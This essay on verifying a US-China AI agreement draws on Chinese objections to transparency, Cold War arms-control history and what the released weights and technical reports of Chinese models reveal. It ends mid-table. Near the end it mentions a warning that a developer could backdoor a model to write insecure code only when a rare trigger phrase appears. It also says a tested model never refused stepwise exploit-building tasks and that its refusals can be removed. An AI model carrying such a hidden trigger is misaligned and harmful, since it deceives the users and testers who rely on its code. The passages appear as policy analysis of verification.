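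Inspections would need China's permission, but this objection is weaker than it looks because the United States can refuse to sign a treaty that doesn't grant it. If China signed and later turned inspectors away, the Americans would know at once, and the treaty could count the refusal as a breach. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspections already rely on a similar presumption. Permission would still not help inspectors find sites that China hid from them.

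The other answer is that narrower agreements need less evidence. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could then skip some of the four checks. To verify a release test, they would need to confirm that the tested model is the one on sale and that the results are genuine, but they would not need to search for hidden data centers. The UK AI Security Institute has already tried confidential testing of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology nonprofit. Baker and colleagues suspect that skilled attackers could break current versions of the technology, so it is not yet ready for use against a hostile state.

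Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, show how much evidence a strict agreement would require. Their draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which is less than it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. They would also interview researchers, because the draft bans some research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

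Weaker agreements also achieve less. The R Street Institute and McGuire already accept modest talks, so showing that such talks need little verification does not answer their objection to binding limits. The researchers can argue only that China could be observed well enough to verify such limits if it let inspectors in and governments spent several years developing the tools. Sheehan concedes that his approach "might well prove insufficient", in which case governments would have to adapt quickly. They could send people to count chips within months, but the more advanced devices would take years to develop, so a government that waits until it needs a strict treaty will not have them in time.

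A treaty would also have to be reciprocal, so Washington would have to agree to let Chinese inspectors count chips in American data centers and question American engineers.

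## The Chinese case against transparency on American terms

Chinese officials and scholars object that equal disclosure would not burden both countries equally. They developed this argument in relation to nuclear weapons, and Chinese commentators now apply parts of it to AI.

### Why a small arsenal stays hidden

*Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (Li and Zhao, 2016), a collection of essays by Chinese experts, includes one on transparency by Wu Riqiang, a missile designer turned political scientist. Wu traces the official position to a paper China gave the United Nations in 1991. In it, China said transparency must not make any state less secure and states should take part voluntarily. Two years later Peng Qingyuan, a Chinese legislator, added that the countries with the largest and most advanced arsenals should disclose theirs first.

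The reasoning starts from how a country ensures it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. The United States and Russia rely on having many weapons, while Britain and France each keep at least one quiet submarine at sea. Wu wrote that China had few weapons and no quiet submarines, so it had to keep an attacker uncertain about how many missiles it had and where they were.

When Chinese scholars say that transparency favors the strong, they mean that disclosure endangers a small arsenal more than a large or well-hidden one. Suppose a country hides 20 missiles among 200 sites, and an attacker can destroy 100 sites. Striking blindly, the attacker destroys about 10 missiles and has to expect retaliation with the other 10. With a list of locations, it can destroy all 20. A country with thousands of warheads, or with submarines that nobody can find, loses very little by publishing its total.

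Wu thought China could safely reveal the rough size of its arsenal (at most 300 warheads, by the estimate he used) and the names and flight tests of new missiles, which would even help deter an attack. He wanted to withhold exact numbers, locations and technical details such as guidance systems.

Chinese officials also say that openness about intentions matters more than openness about forces. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) repeats this position and presents China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first as "the most practical measure of transparency". Western scholars usually answer that a government can lie about its intentions and can change them much faster than its forces. In the terms used earlier, a promise may lower *p*, the assumed chance of cheating, but it does not change *d*,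 the chance of detecting it.

Many Chinese scholars add that trust has to come before transparency, and some history supports Wu. In the 1980s and 1990s, American visitors saw almost all the facilities where China developed nuclear weapons, and the Chinese knew some of the visitors were intelligence officers. The visits ended after a 1999 congressional report accused China of stealing American warhead designs, which China denied. This is discouraging for treaty monitoring, because the access ended when relations soured, which is when monitors would need it most.

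If China hides its nuclear forces because they are small, it should become more open as they grow. *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons* (Li, 2015) listed transparency among the most obvious recent changes in Chinese nuclear policy. Since then, China has rapidly expanded its arsenal while resisting commitments to transparency, according to The Wire China's *Why China's Nuclear Ambitions are Worrying the World*. China's white paper on nuclear policy gave only a "limited glimpse" of the reasons for the build-up, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025).

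China may still feel too weak to open up, or its secrecy may have other causes. Wu himself blamed some of it on habit. Chinese officials classified too much and had no routine for declassifying anything. They kept the address of the missile force's headquarters secret even though foreign leaders had visited the building.

### Safety talks as containment

In a post on 30 August 2026, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster CCTV, demanded that the United States first apply safety, disclosure and audit rules to its own AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The account also warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China's technological rise, The Korea Times reported. Xi Jinping had made a milder version of the point in July, when he said that AI must stay under human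 control but opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

An account like this can put forward a position without committing the government to it. Less than four weeks after the post, Beijing agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel, although Washington had not met the condition. Either the condition was a bargaining position, or Beijing does not yet consider the talks substantive.

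The suspicion behind the Chinese case has some basis. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. According to the Associated Press, he wrote that a global slowdown would require China's cooperation, and also that the United States should slow China's progress, partly by denying it the best chips. The state-run Global Times called his remarks a "Cold War playbook". Chris McGuire's argument that China would be more likely to keep an agreement once it had fallen further behind must sound similar in Beijing.

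Analysts at Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, point out that Washington wants to discuss shared dangers while it expands sanctions and export controls. They also fault their own government, which asks for technical talks but has not published a clear agenda.

American officials may sincerely fear an AI accident and still want China to stay behind, so anything Beijing discloses for the sake of safety could also help Washington hold China back.

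Chinese officials can also point out that their companies publish more. Most leading American models are closed, while Chinese developers release the weights of theirs. The Associated Press reported that Xi has urged the BRICS countries to set up an open-source AI community. Anthropic announced its cybersecurity model Mythos in April 2026 and gave access to a small group of approved organizations. Chinese officials asked for access and did not get it, according to a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. Chinese engineers therefore cannot examine an American model that worries their government, while Americans can download most Chinese models.

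Another complaint is that American promises may not last. In the white paper, the State Council Information Office accuses "a certain country" of undermining arms control by withdrawing from agreements. It doesn't name the country, but the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 and a missile treaty with Russia in 2019. American analysts see a related problem. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that because senior officials change every four years, it is harder to turn a leaders' agreement into working cooperation.

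The prospect of an American withdrawal makes disclosure riskier for China. If China opened its data centers to American inspectors for three years and a new US president then left the treaty, the United States would keep everything its inspectors had learned.

### How monitoring can block a deal that both sides want

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman model this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). One state could arm in secret, and another wants to be sure that it does not. Both would prefer an agreement because it would save money and reduce danger. But monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or out-arm the other than keep the deal.

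The deterrence requirement can be written as a formula. Let *q* be the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, *k* its cost, and *W* the value of success compared with getting caught and punished. Let *R* be the largest reward that the monitoring state can offer for keeping the deal, and *d* the chance that it detects the effort during the period. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, cheating does not pay if

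**[*q* + *d*(1 − *q*)]*R* ≥ *qW* − *k***

The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose. The cheater loses it if its effort succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapon, or if the effort fails but the monitor notices it. The right side is the expected gain from trying.

With *q* = 0.1, *k* = 1, *R* = 10 and *W* = 50, the gain is 4 and *d* must be at least 0.33. If success is worth 90 instead of 50, *d* must be at least 0.78. If any monitoring with *d* above 0.6 would expose too much to be safe, the two states can settle on any level between 0.33 and 0.6 when the stakes are lower. When the stakes are higher, no level works, and both states keep arming although both would have preferred a deal.

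Coe and Vaynman show that without the security problem, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the state under inspection would lose nothing by opening up further. The security problem blocks a deal because the monitoring state cannot credibly promise to ignore the other things it learns. The problem does not arise if the monitoring state's satellites and spies already detect enough, since the other state then doesn't have to let anyone in.

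Iraq under Saddam Hussein is their starkest case. The office responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programs also guarded Saddam, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspectors could not rule out a weapons program without learning how he could be attacked, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to these sites, and senior American officials took that as a sign of guilt, although Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996.

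Democracies have refused inspections for similar reasons. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of air and land forces partly because they would have shown how little it had in store, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards without inspections. Britain's refusal supports Wu's claim that transparency is most dangerous for a country with weaknesses to hide.

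### Data centers and model weights

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse where a military capability looks like a civilian one, because inspectors then have to look more closely. They do not discuss AI, but a data center is an extreme case, since the same chips can do commercial or military work.

| What inspectors would check | What else they might learn | How a rival could use it |
|---|---|---|
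| Number and type of chips | How short of compute the country is, and which restricted chips it has obtained | Tighten export controls and pursue the suppliers |
| Work the chips are doing | Training methods, customers' data, military users | Copy the methods or spy on the users |
| Power and cooling systems | Weak points of the site | Plan sabotage or an attack |
| Model weights | The whole model, if they can copy it | Run it and search it for flaws |

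A chip count is probably riskier for China than for the United States, because an exact inventory could confirm China's shortage of compute and lead American investigators to smugglers. The United States has more to lose from an inspection of weights, because a Chinese inspector who copied them would have the model, whereas inspecting a missile doesn't give the inspector a missile. Chinese models whose weights are already public don't carry that risk.

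In the model, inspections are more dangerous for closed states and at military facilities, where inspectors are more likely to come across other secrets. A commercial data center run by a company like Alibaba would be easier to open than an army laboratory. Under the nuclear deal with Iran, inspectors closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants but not the military bases where Iran reportedly tested explosives. A similar AI agreement might be acceptable to Beijing, but it would leave out the sites that American critics worry about most.

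Negotiators can sometimes get around the trade-off. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Americans devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Confidential computing would apply the same idea to model weights through pass-or-fail tests, if engineers can make it secure enough. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral monitor that reports only whether a state is complying. Both governments would have to trust the monitor, and Beijing knows that American intelligence used the UN inspections in Iraq to spy.

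### The American reply

The argument from open models is weaker than it seems, because testing them reveals nothing about secret state projects. China would learn just as little about classified American programs from published American weights, so publishing weights would not establish whether either side was complying.

The more serious reply is that a weaker country that hides its forces invites others to assume the worst. The Washington Free Beacon's *China's Great Nuclear Wall* quotes the Obama administration's statement, in its nuclear policy review, that China's lack of transparency "raises questions" about its future intentions. Wu cites guesses that went much further. A Georgetown University research team estimated that China had 3,000 nuclear weapons, and a Russian expert estimated 1,600 to 1,800, while estimates based on how much nuclear material China had produced allowed for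 only a few hundred.

Wu called such speculation irresponsible, but he conceded that it had led some foreign scholars who believed the high figures to oppose further cuts in their own countries' arsenals. He recommended that China publish an upper limit of 300 or 500 warheads, which would reassure other countries without helping anyone find the missiles.

The case for secrecy is weaker in AI in one respect. Doubt about the number and location of its missiles protects China's ability to retaliate, but it is hard to see what doubt about a civilian model's progress would protect. If Americans overestimate that progress, they will probably build faster and tighten their export controls. China would still have reason to hide where its chips come from and how its engineers train models. It could publish a ceiling on its total compute, similar to Wu's ceiling on warheads, without revealing either,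 although the Americans would need some way to check it.

In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution proposes starting smaller, with what he calls "selective sharing". The two governments would exchange limited information about AI incidents, some of it already public, before negotiating what each must disclose. Neither would reveal much that a rival could use, but the exchange wouldn't show whether the other side was keeping any stricter commitments.

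## What the Cold War record shows

Some Chinese officials suspect that inspection is a cover for spying, and some Americans reply that an open country cannot safely sign an agreement with a closed one. Both are repeating arguments from the Cold War, when the Soviet Union raised the same objection to inspection. Many Cold War secrets have since become public, so historians can compare what each government believed about the other with what was true.

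### Open Skies

On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. According to *Open Skies*, a study of the proposal, he wanted to test whether the Soviets were serious about disarmament and to reduce Soviet military secrecy.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, gave his answer at the buffet that evening. The American diplomat Charles Bohlen, in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955), called the reaction "100 percent negative". Khrushchev thought the flights would only confirm the fragments of information the two intelligence services already had. He wanted the countries to reduce their weapons first, while Eisenhower's plan would have left the weapons in place.

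Khrushchev had a point that the United States would gain more from aerial photography. Soviet planners could already learn a good deal about the United States from its newspapers and published budgets, so they probably had less to discover from the air. Eisenhower replied that aerial photographs would reassure both countries against surprise attack.

The Soviets had their own plan, which would have put inspectors at ports and airports to watch for army movements. A week after the summit, Eisenhower told his National Security Council that he had offered to accept the Soviet plan if Khrushchev accepted Open Skies, and that Khrushchev had not replied, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). Each leader proposed inspections for the kind of attack he feared most. Some Americans disliked mutual flights too.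 Senator William Knowland imagined hundreds of Soviet planes dropping nuclear bombs during their "peaceful" reconnaissance.

Moscow rejected the proposal, and the Americans took photographs without permission. U-2 spy planes flew over the Soviet Union from 1956 until the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. That August, an American satellite sent back its first usable pictures.

### The missile gap

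The Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite that October. In February 1959 Khrushchev claimed that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact in a paper that June, according to an agency history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a large and growing Soviet lead.

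The analysts had little other evidence. Foreigners could not travel in most of the Soviet Union, and Western intelligence services had no well-placed agent in the missile program for most of the 1950s. The military services made guesses that tended to support their budget requests. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, gave the highest numbers. The 1960 forecasts in the first three rows below come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

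| Estimate of Soviet ICBMs ready to launch | For 1961 | For mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

In June 1961 the agencies still jointly estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 ICBM launchers. A memorandum of 6 September, which the U.S. State Department has published, called that figure probably too high. Two weeks later the agencies cut it to between 10 and 25, which the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) calls a "sharp downward revision". The CIA's forecast from the year before had been at least six times too high. Even the new figure was an overestimate, since the Soviets had deployed their first ICBM at only one operational site.

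Satellites did the most to improve American knowledge of Soviet missiles. Bird and Bird write that the first fully successful satellite produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, also reported in spring 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing and had very few missiles.

Although proving that something does not exist normally means looking everywhere, the analysts could rule out a large ICBM force, and with it a missile gap, with good satellite coverage of only a little more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. The same coverage could still have missed a single launch complex. If a monitor can see half of the likely places, one hidden site has a 50% chance of escaping notice, but ten sites scattered at random have only about a 0.1% chance of all escaping.

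American openness also misled people. The public could read about American missiles that failed on the launch pad, and grew pessimistic about a program that was ahead of the Soviet one by 1961 and probably by 1959. Anyone who judged the two programs by public information would have wrongly ranked the Soviet one higher.

Soviet secrecy did harm in this case by hiding how small the Soviet missile force was. The United States responded to Khrushchev's bluff by speeding up about a dozen weapons programs, and he then had to catch up with the missiles it built.

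### What satellites could count

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements on strategic weapons in 1972, and designed them to be verifiable by satellite. The interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze the number of fixed ICBM launchers and capped the number of launchers on submarines. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. Under both agreements, each side would verify compliance using "national technical means", such as satellites. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to deliberately hide things from them.

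SALT I limited launchers because they were harder to hide than missiles or warheads. A missile can be stored in a shed and a warhead fits under a nose cone, but a silo takes a long time to dig and can't be moved. However, the number of launchers is a poor measure of destructive power. The agreement did not limit warheads, so both countries put several on each missile and added thousands without violating it.

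The ABM Treaty's rule on radars followed the same logic. Small interceptors are easy to build and hide, but a nationwide defense also needs huge radars to guide them, and those take years to build. The treaty therefore allowed each country to build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward", as quoted in a U.S. State Department document. A radar on the border that faces out can warn of an attack, but one in the interior can also direct the defense. Satellite images can show where a radar is and which way it faces.

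This approach got harder as weapons changed. By 1985 satellites could make out objects four inches across, but the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* listed several problems they could not resolve. New ICBMs were mobile, and a nuclear cruise missile looked the same from above as a conventional one. The Soviets also encoded the radio signals from their test flights, so American analysts could not always tell whether a missile was a new type, which the second SALT agreement restricted, or a permitted upgrade.

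### Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a ten-story radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It stood more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across some 2,500 miles of Soviet territory. The Soviets had been building it for about four years. Clouds and long northern nights had delayed its discovery, but the Americans still found it well before 1987, when they expected it to start working.

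The Soviet government said that the station was for tracking objects in space. Vitaly Katayev, an arms control specialist on the Central Committee staff, wrote in an internal note in December 1986 that it contradicted the treaty because it faced inward. The government kept denying the violation in public for almost three more years. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reported that on 23 October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. He implied that the military had misled civilian leaders. That may be true of the early years, but Katayev's note shows that party officials knew of the violation well before the government admitted it.

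The discovery of the radar strengthened the argument about open and closed societies, which had changed since 1955. Eisenhower had wanted to open up the Soviet Union as a first step towards disarmament, but many of Ronald Reagan's supporters doubted that the United States should sign any agreement with it. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983), published within weeks of the discovery, complained that the administration had stayed "strangely silent" and that Congress was ignoring the evidence. Colin Gray, president of the think tank where Michaela Dodge now works, said the government should not negotiate new agreements until it had a policy for dealing with Soviet cheating on the old ones.

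Others doubted that American intelligence was reliable. *Disinformation*, an article from the CIA's files, argued that the agency could not verify an arms control agreement because the Soviets could feed it false information. One of its examples was "Fedora", a KGB officer at the United Nations who offered his services to the FBI.

The critics were right about Krasnoyarsk, but the monitoring had worked, and their complaint was mostly about the American response. The administration could not agree on one. Pentagon officials wanted the United States to commit "offsetting violations", the arms control agency wanted the Soviets to settle old charges before any new deal, and the State Department wanted clearer treaty language. Reagan's advisers later split over whether to declare the radar a "material breach", according to the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988,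 Volume XLIV, Part 1*. That declaration would have allowed the United States to suspend or leave the treaty. In November 1988 the National Security Council staff were still calling the radar a "significant violation", according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

The Soviets agreed to dismantle the Siberian radar station without ever having switched it on, and the ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew. An unnamed expert in *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* had thought the station's discovery marked the beginning of the end of the treaty's limits on the Soviets.

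By 1985 the administration had accused the Soviets of 14 violations, which it rated from "questionable" to "certain". Kenneth Adelman, who ran the arms control agency, said that none had yet damaged American security. He suggested that the two countries might show restraint in parallel without formal treaties, much as Matt Sheehan now proposes for AI safety. The Soviets had complaints too. When Shevardnadze admitted the violation, he demanded a clear answer about radars that the Americans were modernizing in Greenland and England.

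### A treaty without inspectors

In April 1972, a month before signing SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. It banned the development and production of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections.

By then, Soviet leaders had already decided to build a new program. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the Politburo, worried that Soviet biology was falling behind the West and saw that the military would pay to help it catch up. "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support," he reportedly said, though Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is authentic. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, which was set up in the mid-1970s and posed as a civilian organization. Its scientists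 used genetic engineering to make germs deadlier or harder to identify.

American intelligence on the Soviet biological weapons program was poor. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas judged it "meager and often of dubious value" for the 1970s and only slightly better for the 1980s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The best clue came from an accident in 1979, when anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise.

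Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program from the inside. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, reconstructs the Soviet response from internal papers. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed exchanging some information with the Americans. Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict all the country's statements that it had no such weapons, and the ministry backed down. In May the British and American ambassadors formally protested. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a misleading account of the program.

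In August 1990, Shevardnadze brought a prepared statement to a meeting with the American secretary of state: "We have no biological weapons." Nine months earlier, he had told parliament that it was important to admit mistakes. Western experts first visited the laboratories in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the convention. A second defector, Biopreparat's deputy director Ken Alibek, arrived in the United States that autumn and later told his story in *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman 1999).

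Most Soviet officials did not know about the biological weapons program either. Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed former Soviet military planners at length about strategy and weapons. Zilinskas notes that the words "biology" and "biological" do not appear in the two volumes that resulted, although Pasechnik had already told the British about the program. Most of what historians now know comes from people who worked in Biopreparat. The military laboratories are still closed to outsiders, and Russian officials again deny that the program existed.

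Some of the buildings were large, including a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that was ready to make tons of anthrax. A satellite could photograph the plant but not show what it was for, because factories that grow bacteria for vaccines or pesticides use much of the same equipment. The radar at Krasnoyarsk was different because its location revealed its purpose.

### Poison in a Washington laboratory

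The best-known American case is far smaller. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and extended the order to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, in February 1970. Army scientists at Fort Detrick in Maryland had prepared some toxins for the CIA. CIA employees kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom in a laboratory in Washington instead of destroying them.

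The story came out in 1975, when a Senate committee under Frank Church was investigating newspaper reports that the CIA was spying on Americans. CIA staff found the toxins while the agency was reviewing its own past, and the director, William Colby, told the committee. Church made them the subject of its first public hearing, on 16 September. A CIA chemist, Nathan Gordon, testified that he had decided to keep them without telling the agency's director.

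Critics of AI agreements can fairly say that the comparison favors their case. The Americans had hidden a few containers, far less than the industry the Soviets had hidden, and a Senate committee made an American intelligence chief explain himself on camera. The American episode also did not clearly breach the convention, which took effect only in March 1975 and gave members nine months to destroy their stocks.

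But the toxins stayed secret for five years and were revealed only because of a scandal about something else. Nobody knows how many similar cases never surfaced. A small group of employees had ignored an order from the president, and his own government did not notice. If a Soviet diplomat had asked about toxins in 1973, an American official could have sincerely denied having any.

### What Moscow believed

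The United States had made an effort to show that it was disarming. Reporters watched the army destroy its biological weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation through former weapons laboratories that the American government was turning over to cancer research, but he complained that the visit was superficial.

Former Soviet weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the KGB had briefed all of them about an American program that supposedly continued in secret. In the usual version, the Americans had closed their military laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies. No tour of the old buildings could disprove that. Suppose an official is 90% sure that the Americans are cheating and thinks a guided tour has a 30% chance of turning up evidence if they are. After a tour that finds nothing, he should still be about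 86% sure, by the formula used earlier for the chance of undetected cheating.

American intelligence had also encouraged the suspicion. In the late 1960s it fed the Soviets false reports implying that the United States had a secret biological weapons program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake". Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were making one, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Writing about the same deception in *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

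The effect of the false belief is harder to judge. Ovchinnikov had his own reasons for wanting the program, and the army was worried about China as well as the United States. Scientists who had spent years making weapons also had a motive to say later that they had thought the other side was doing the same. Senior KGB officers probably had the raw intelligence showing that the American program was over, but they did not necessarily pass it on, and Soviet officials who wanted money for weapons had no reason to welcome it.

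American openness even helped the Soviet program technically. During the 1970s the United States declassified many documents on its old biological weapons, and one Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American design described in them. The government reclassified many of the papers in 2001, after they had been available to copy for more than twenty years.

The well-documented deceptions in this history were of two kinds. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force and American intelligence faked a germ program, both trying to look more dangerous than they were, and their opponents built more weapons in response. Biopreparat tried to look harmless. A monitor who learns to distrust boasts will be better at catching exaggeration than concealment.

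### Radars or laboratories

The radar came to light about four years after construction began and the toxins after five. Western governments did not get a full account of the Soviet biological program until 17 years after the convention was signed. Size explains part of the difference, but the plant at Stepnogorsk shows that a monitor must also be able to tell from outside that an object is forbidden.

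The critics group AI with the laboratories. The R Street Institute says that AI has no equivalent of the naval tonnage that diplomats once limited, and Dodge and Hochberg argue that the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control does not fit AI. Both are right that chip counts are a poor measure of an AI program's power, but launcher counts were also a poor measure of a country's nuclear strength, and negotiators used them because launchers could be counted.

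A data center is in some ways easier to regulate than a vaccine factory, because large AI training runs need thousands of specialized chips. But unlike a radar's position, a data center's location does not reveal its purpose, since the same building can serve customers or train a forbidden model. Negotiators who followed the example of 1972 would therefore limit the number of chips or the size of each site, rather than how the chips are used. They should also expect developers to find better algorithms and get more out of the chips they are allowed, much as the number of warheads grew after SALT I.

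Time is a larger problem. The Americans discovered the Krasnoyarsk radar four years late but still had about four years to respond before it could operate. Chris McGuire estimates that China is only eight months behind the United States in AI. If a monitor took four years to find a secret training run, the resulting model would be several generations old by then.

Research on AI algorithms looks much more like the biological program. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, governments would locate and count chips, but would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods, to enforce the restrictions on research. Western governments had no inspectors to conduct such interviews in the Soviet Union. They got their first detailed account of Biopreparat from one of its directors, who defected more than 14 years after the convention took effect.

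## What Chinese model releases and technical reports reveal

Western governments can often download the models that Chinese AI companies make, whereas they needed a defector to learn what Biopreparat was making. Chinese models are therefore a good first test of the critics' premise that a Chinese violation would stay hidden. A company that publishes a model usually also publishes a technical report, in which it describes how it built the model and how well the model performs.

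### What a download shows

The published files contain a model's trained parameters, or weights, and a description of its design, so outsiders can work out the model's size without relying on the developer's claims. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. It uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), because it sends each token to a few of its many specialized subnetworks.

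Running a released model shows what it can do, including things the developer would not advertise. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has published tests of Chinese models since September 2025, starting with NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the model on its own servers, having downloaded it three weeks after Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, released it. A company that recognizes an inspector's account could give it a better-behaved model than other customers get, but it cannot alter weights the inspector has already downloaded.

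Z.ai had published no results on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, its resistance to hijacking or its safeguards, so CAISI measured all three. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working exploit step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. Anyone who runs the model can remove its refusals, so these results understate how easily people could misuse it.

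Outsiders can measure a model's dangerous knowledge in the same way. *Red Lines*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (2026), reports that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 38.6% on a test of virology skills, compared with a human average of 22.6%.

Z.ai's silence about safety is common. Concordia AI found that five of ten leading developers had published safety results, and even that count is lenient, because it would include a developer that reported results for one model and none for its others.

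The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. For example, a developer could train a model to write insecure code only when a prompt contains a rare phrase, and an outside tester who doesn't know the phrase would discover this behavior only by chance. If the model's weights are published, researchers anywhere can continue to test for such behavior.

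Weights do not show what data the developer used, how many training runs failed, what the project cost or which other models the company has. Outsiders depend on what the developer chooses to write about these things.

### DeepSeek's $5.576 million

The best-known figure in any Chinese technical report is probably the cost of training DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks this cost down by stage. DeepSeek trained the model on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for the Chinese market.

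| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, so $5.576 million is not a sum DeepSeek actually paid. DeepSeek also wrote that the total covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and ablation experiments, in which engineers change or remove one part of a design to see what it contributes. The total also excludes salaries, because it is just hours multiplied by a rental price.

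Many people repeated the number without these qualifications. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, people believed DeepSeek had matched the best American models for $6 million, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

Outsiders can check the hours. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took roughly

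**6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations**

Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, or around a third of the H800's maximum speed at 16-bit precision. This is normal for a large training run. If DeepSeek had claimed a tenth of the chip-hours, each chip would have had to run faster than it can. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a different calculation and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours, which is close to DeepSeek's figure.

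However, both checks rely on a token count that only DeepSeek can confirm. V3 used about three times the limit of 10²⁴ operations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If DeepSeek had tried to hide this by claiming to have used 4 trillion tokens, the same formula would give 0.9 × 10²⁴, just under the limit. The weights would not disprove the claim, although testers might wonder how a model with so little training had become so good.

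Other developers disclose less. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) compiles what they have published.

| Model (developer) | Training tokens | Chips | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
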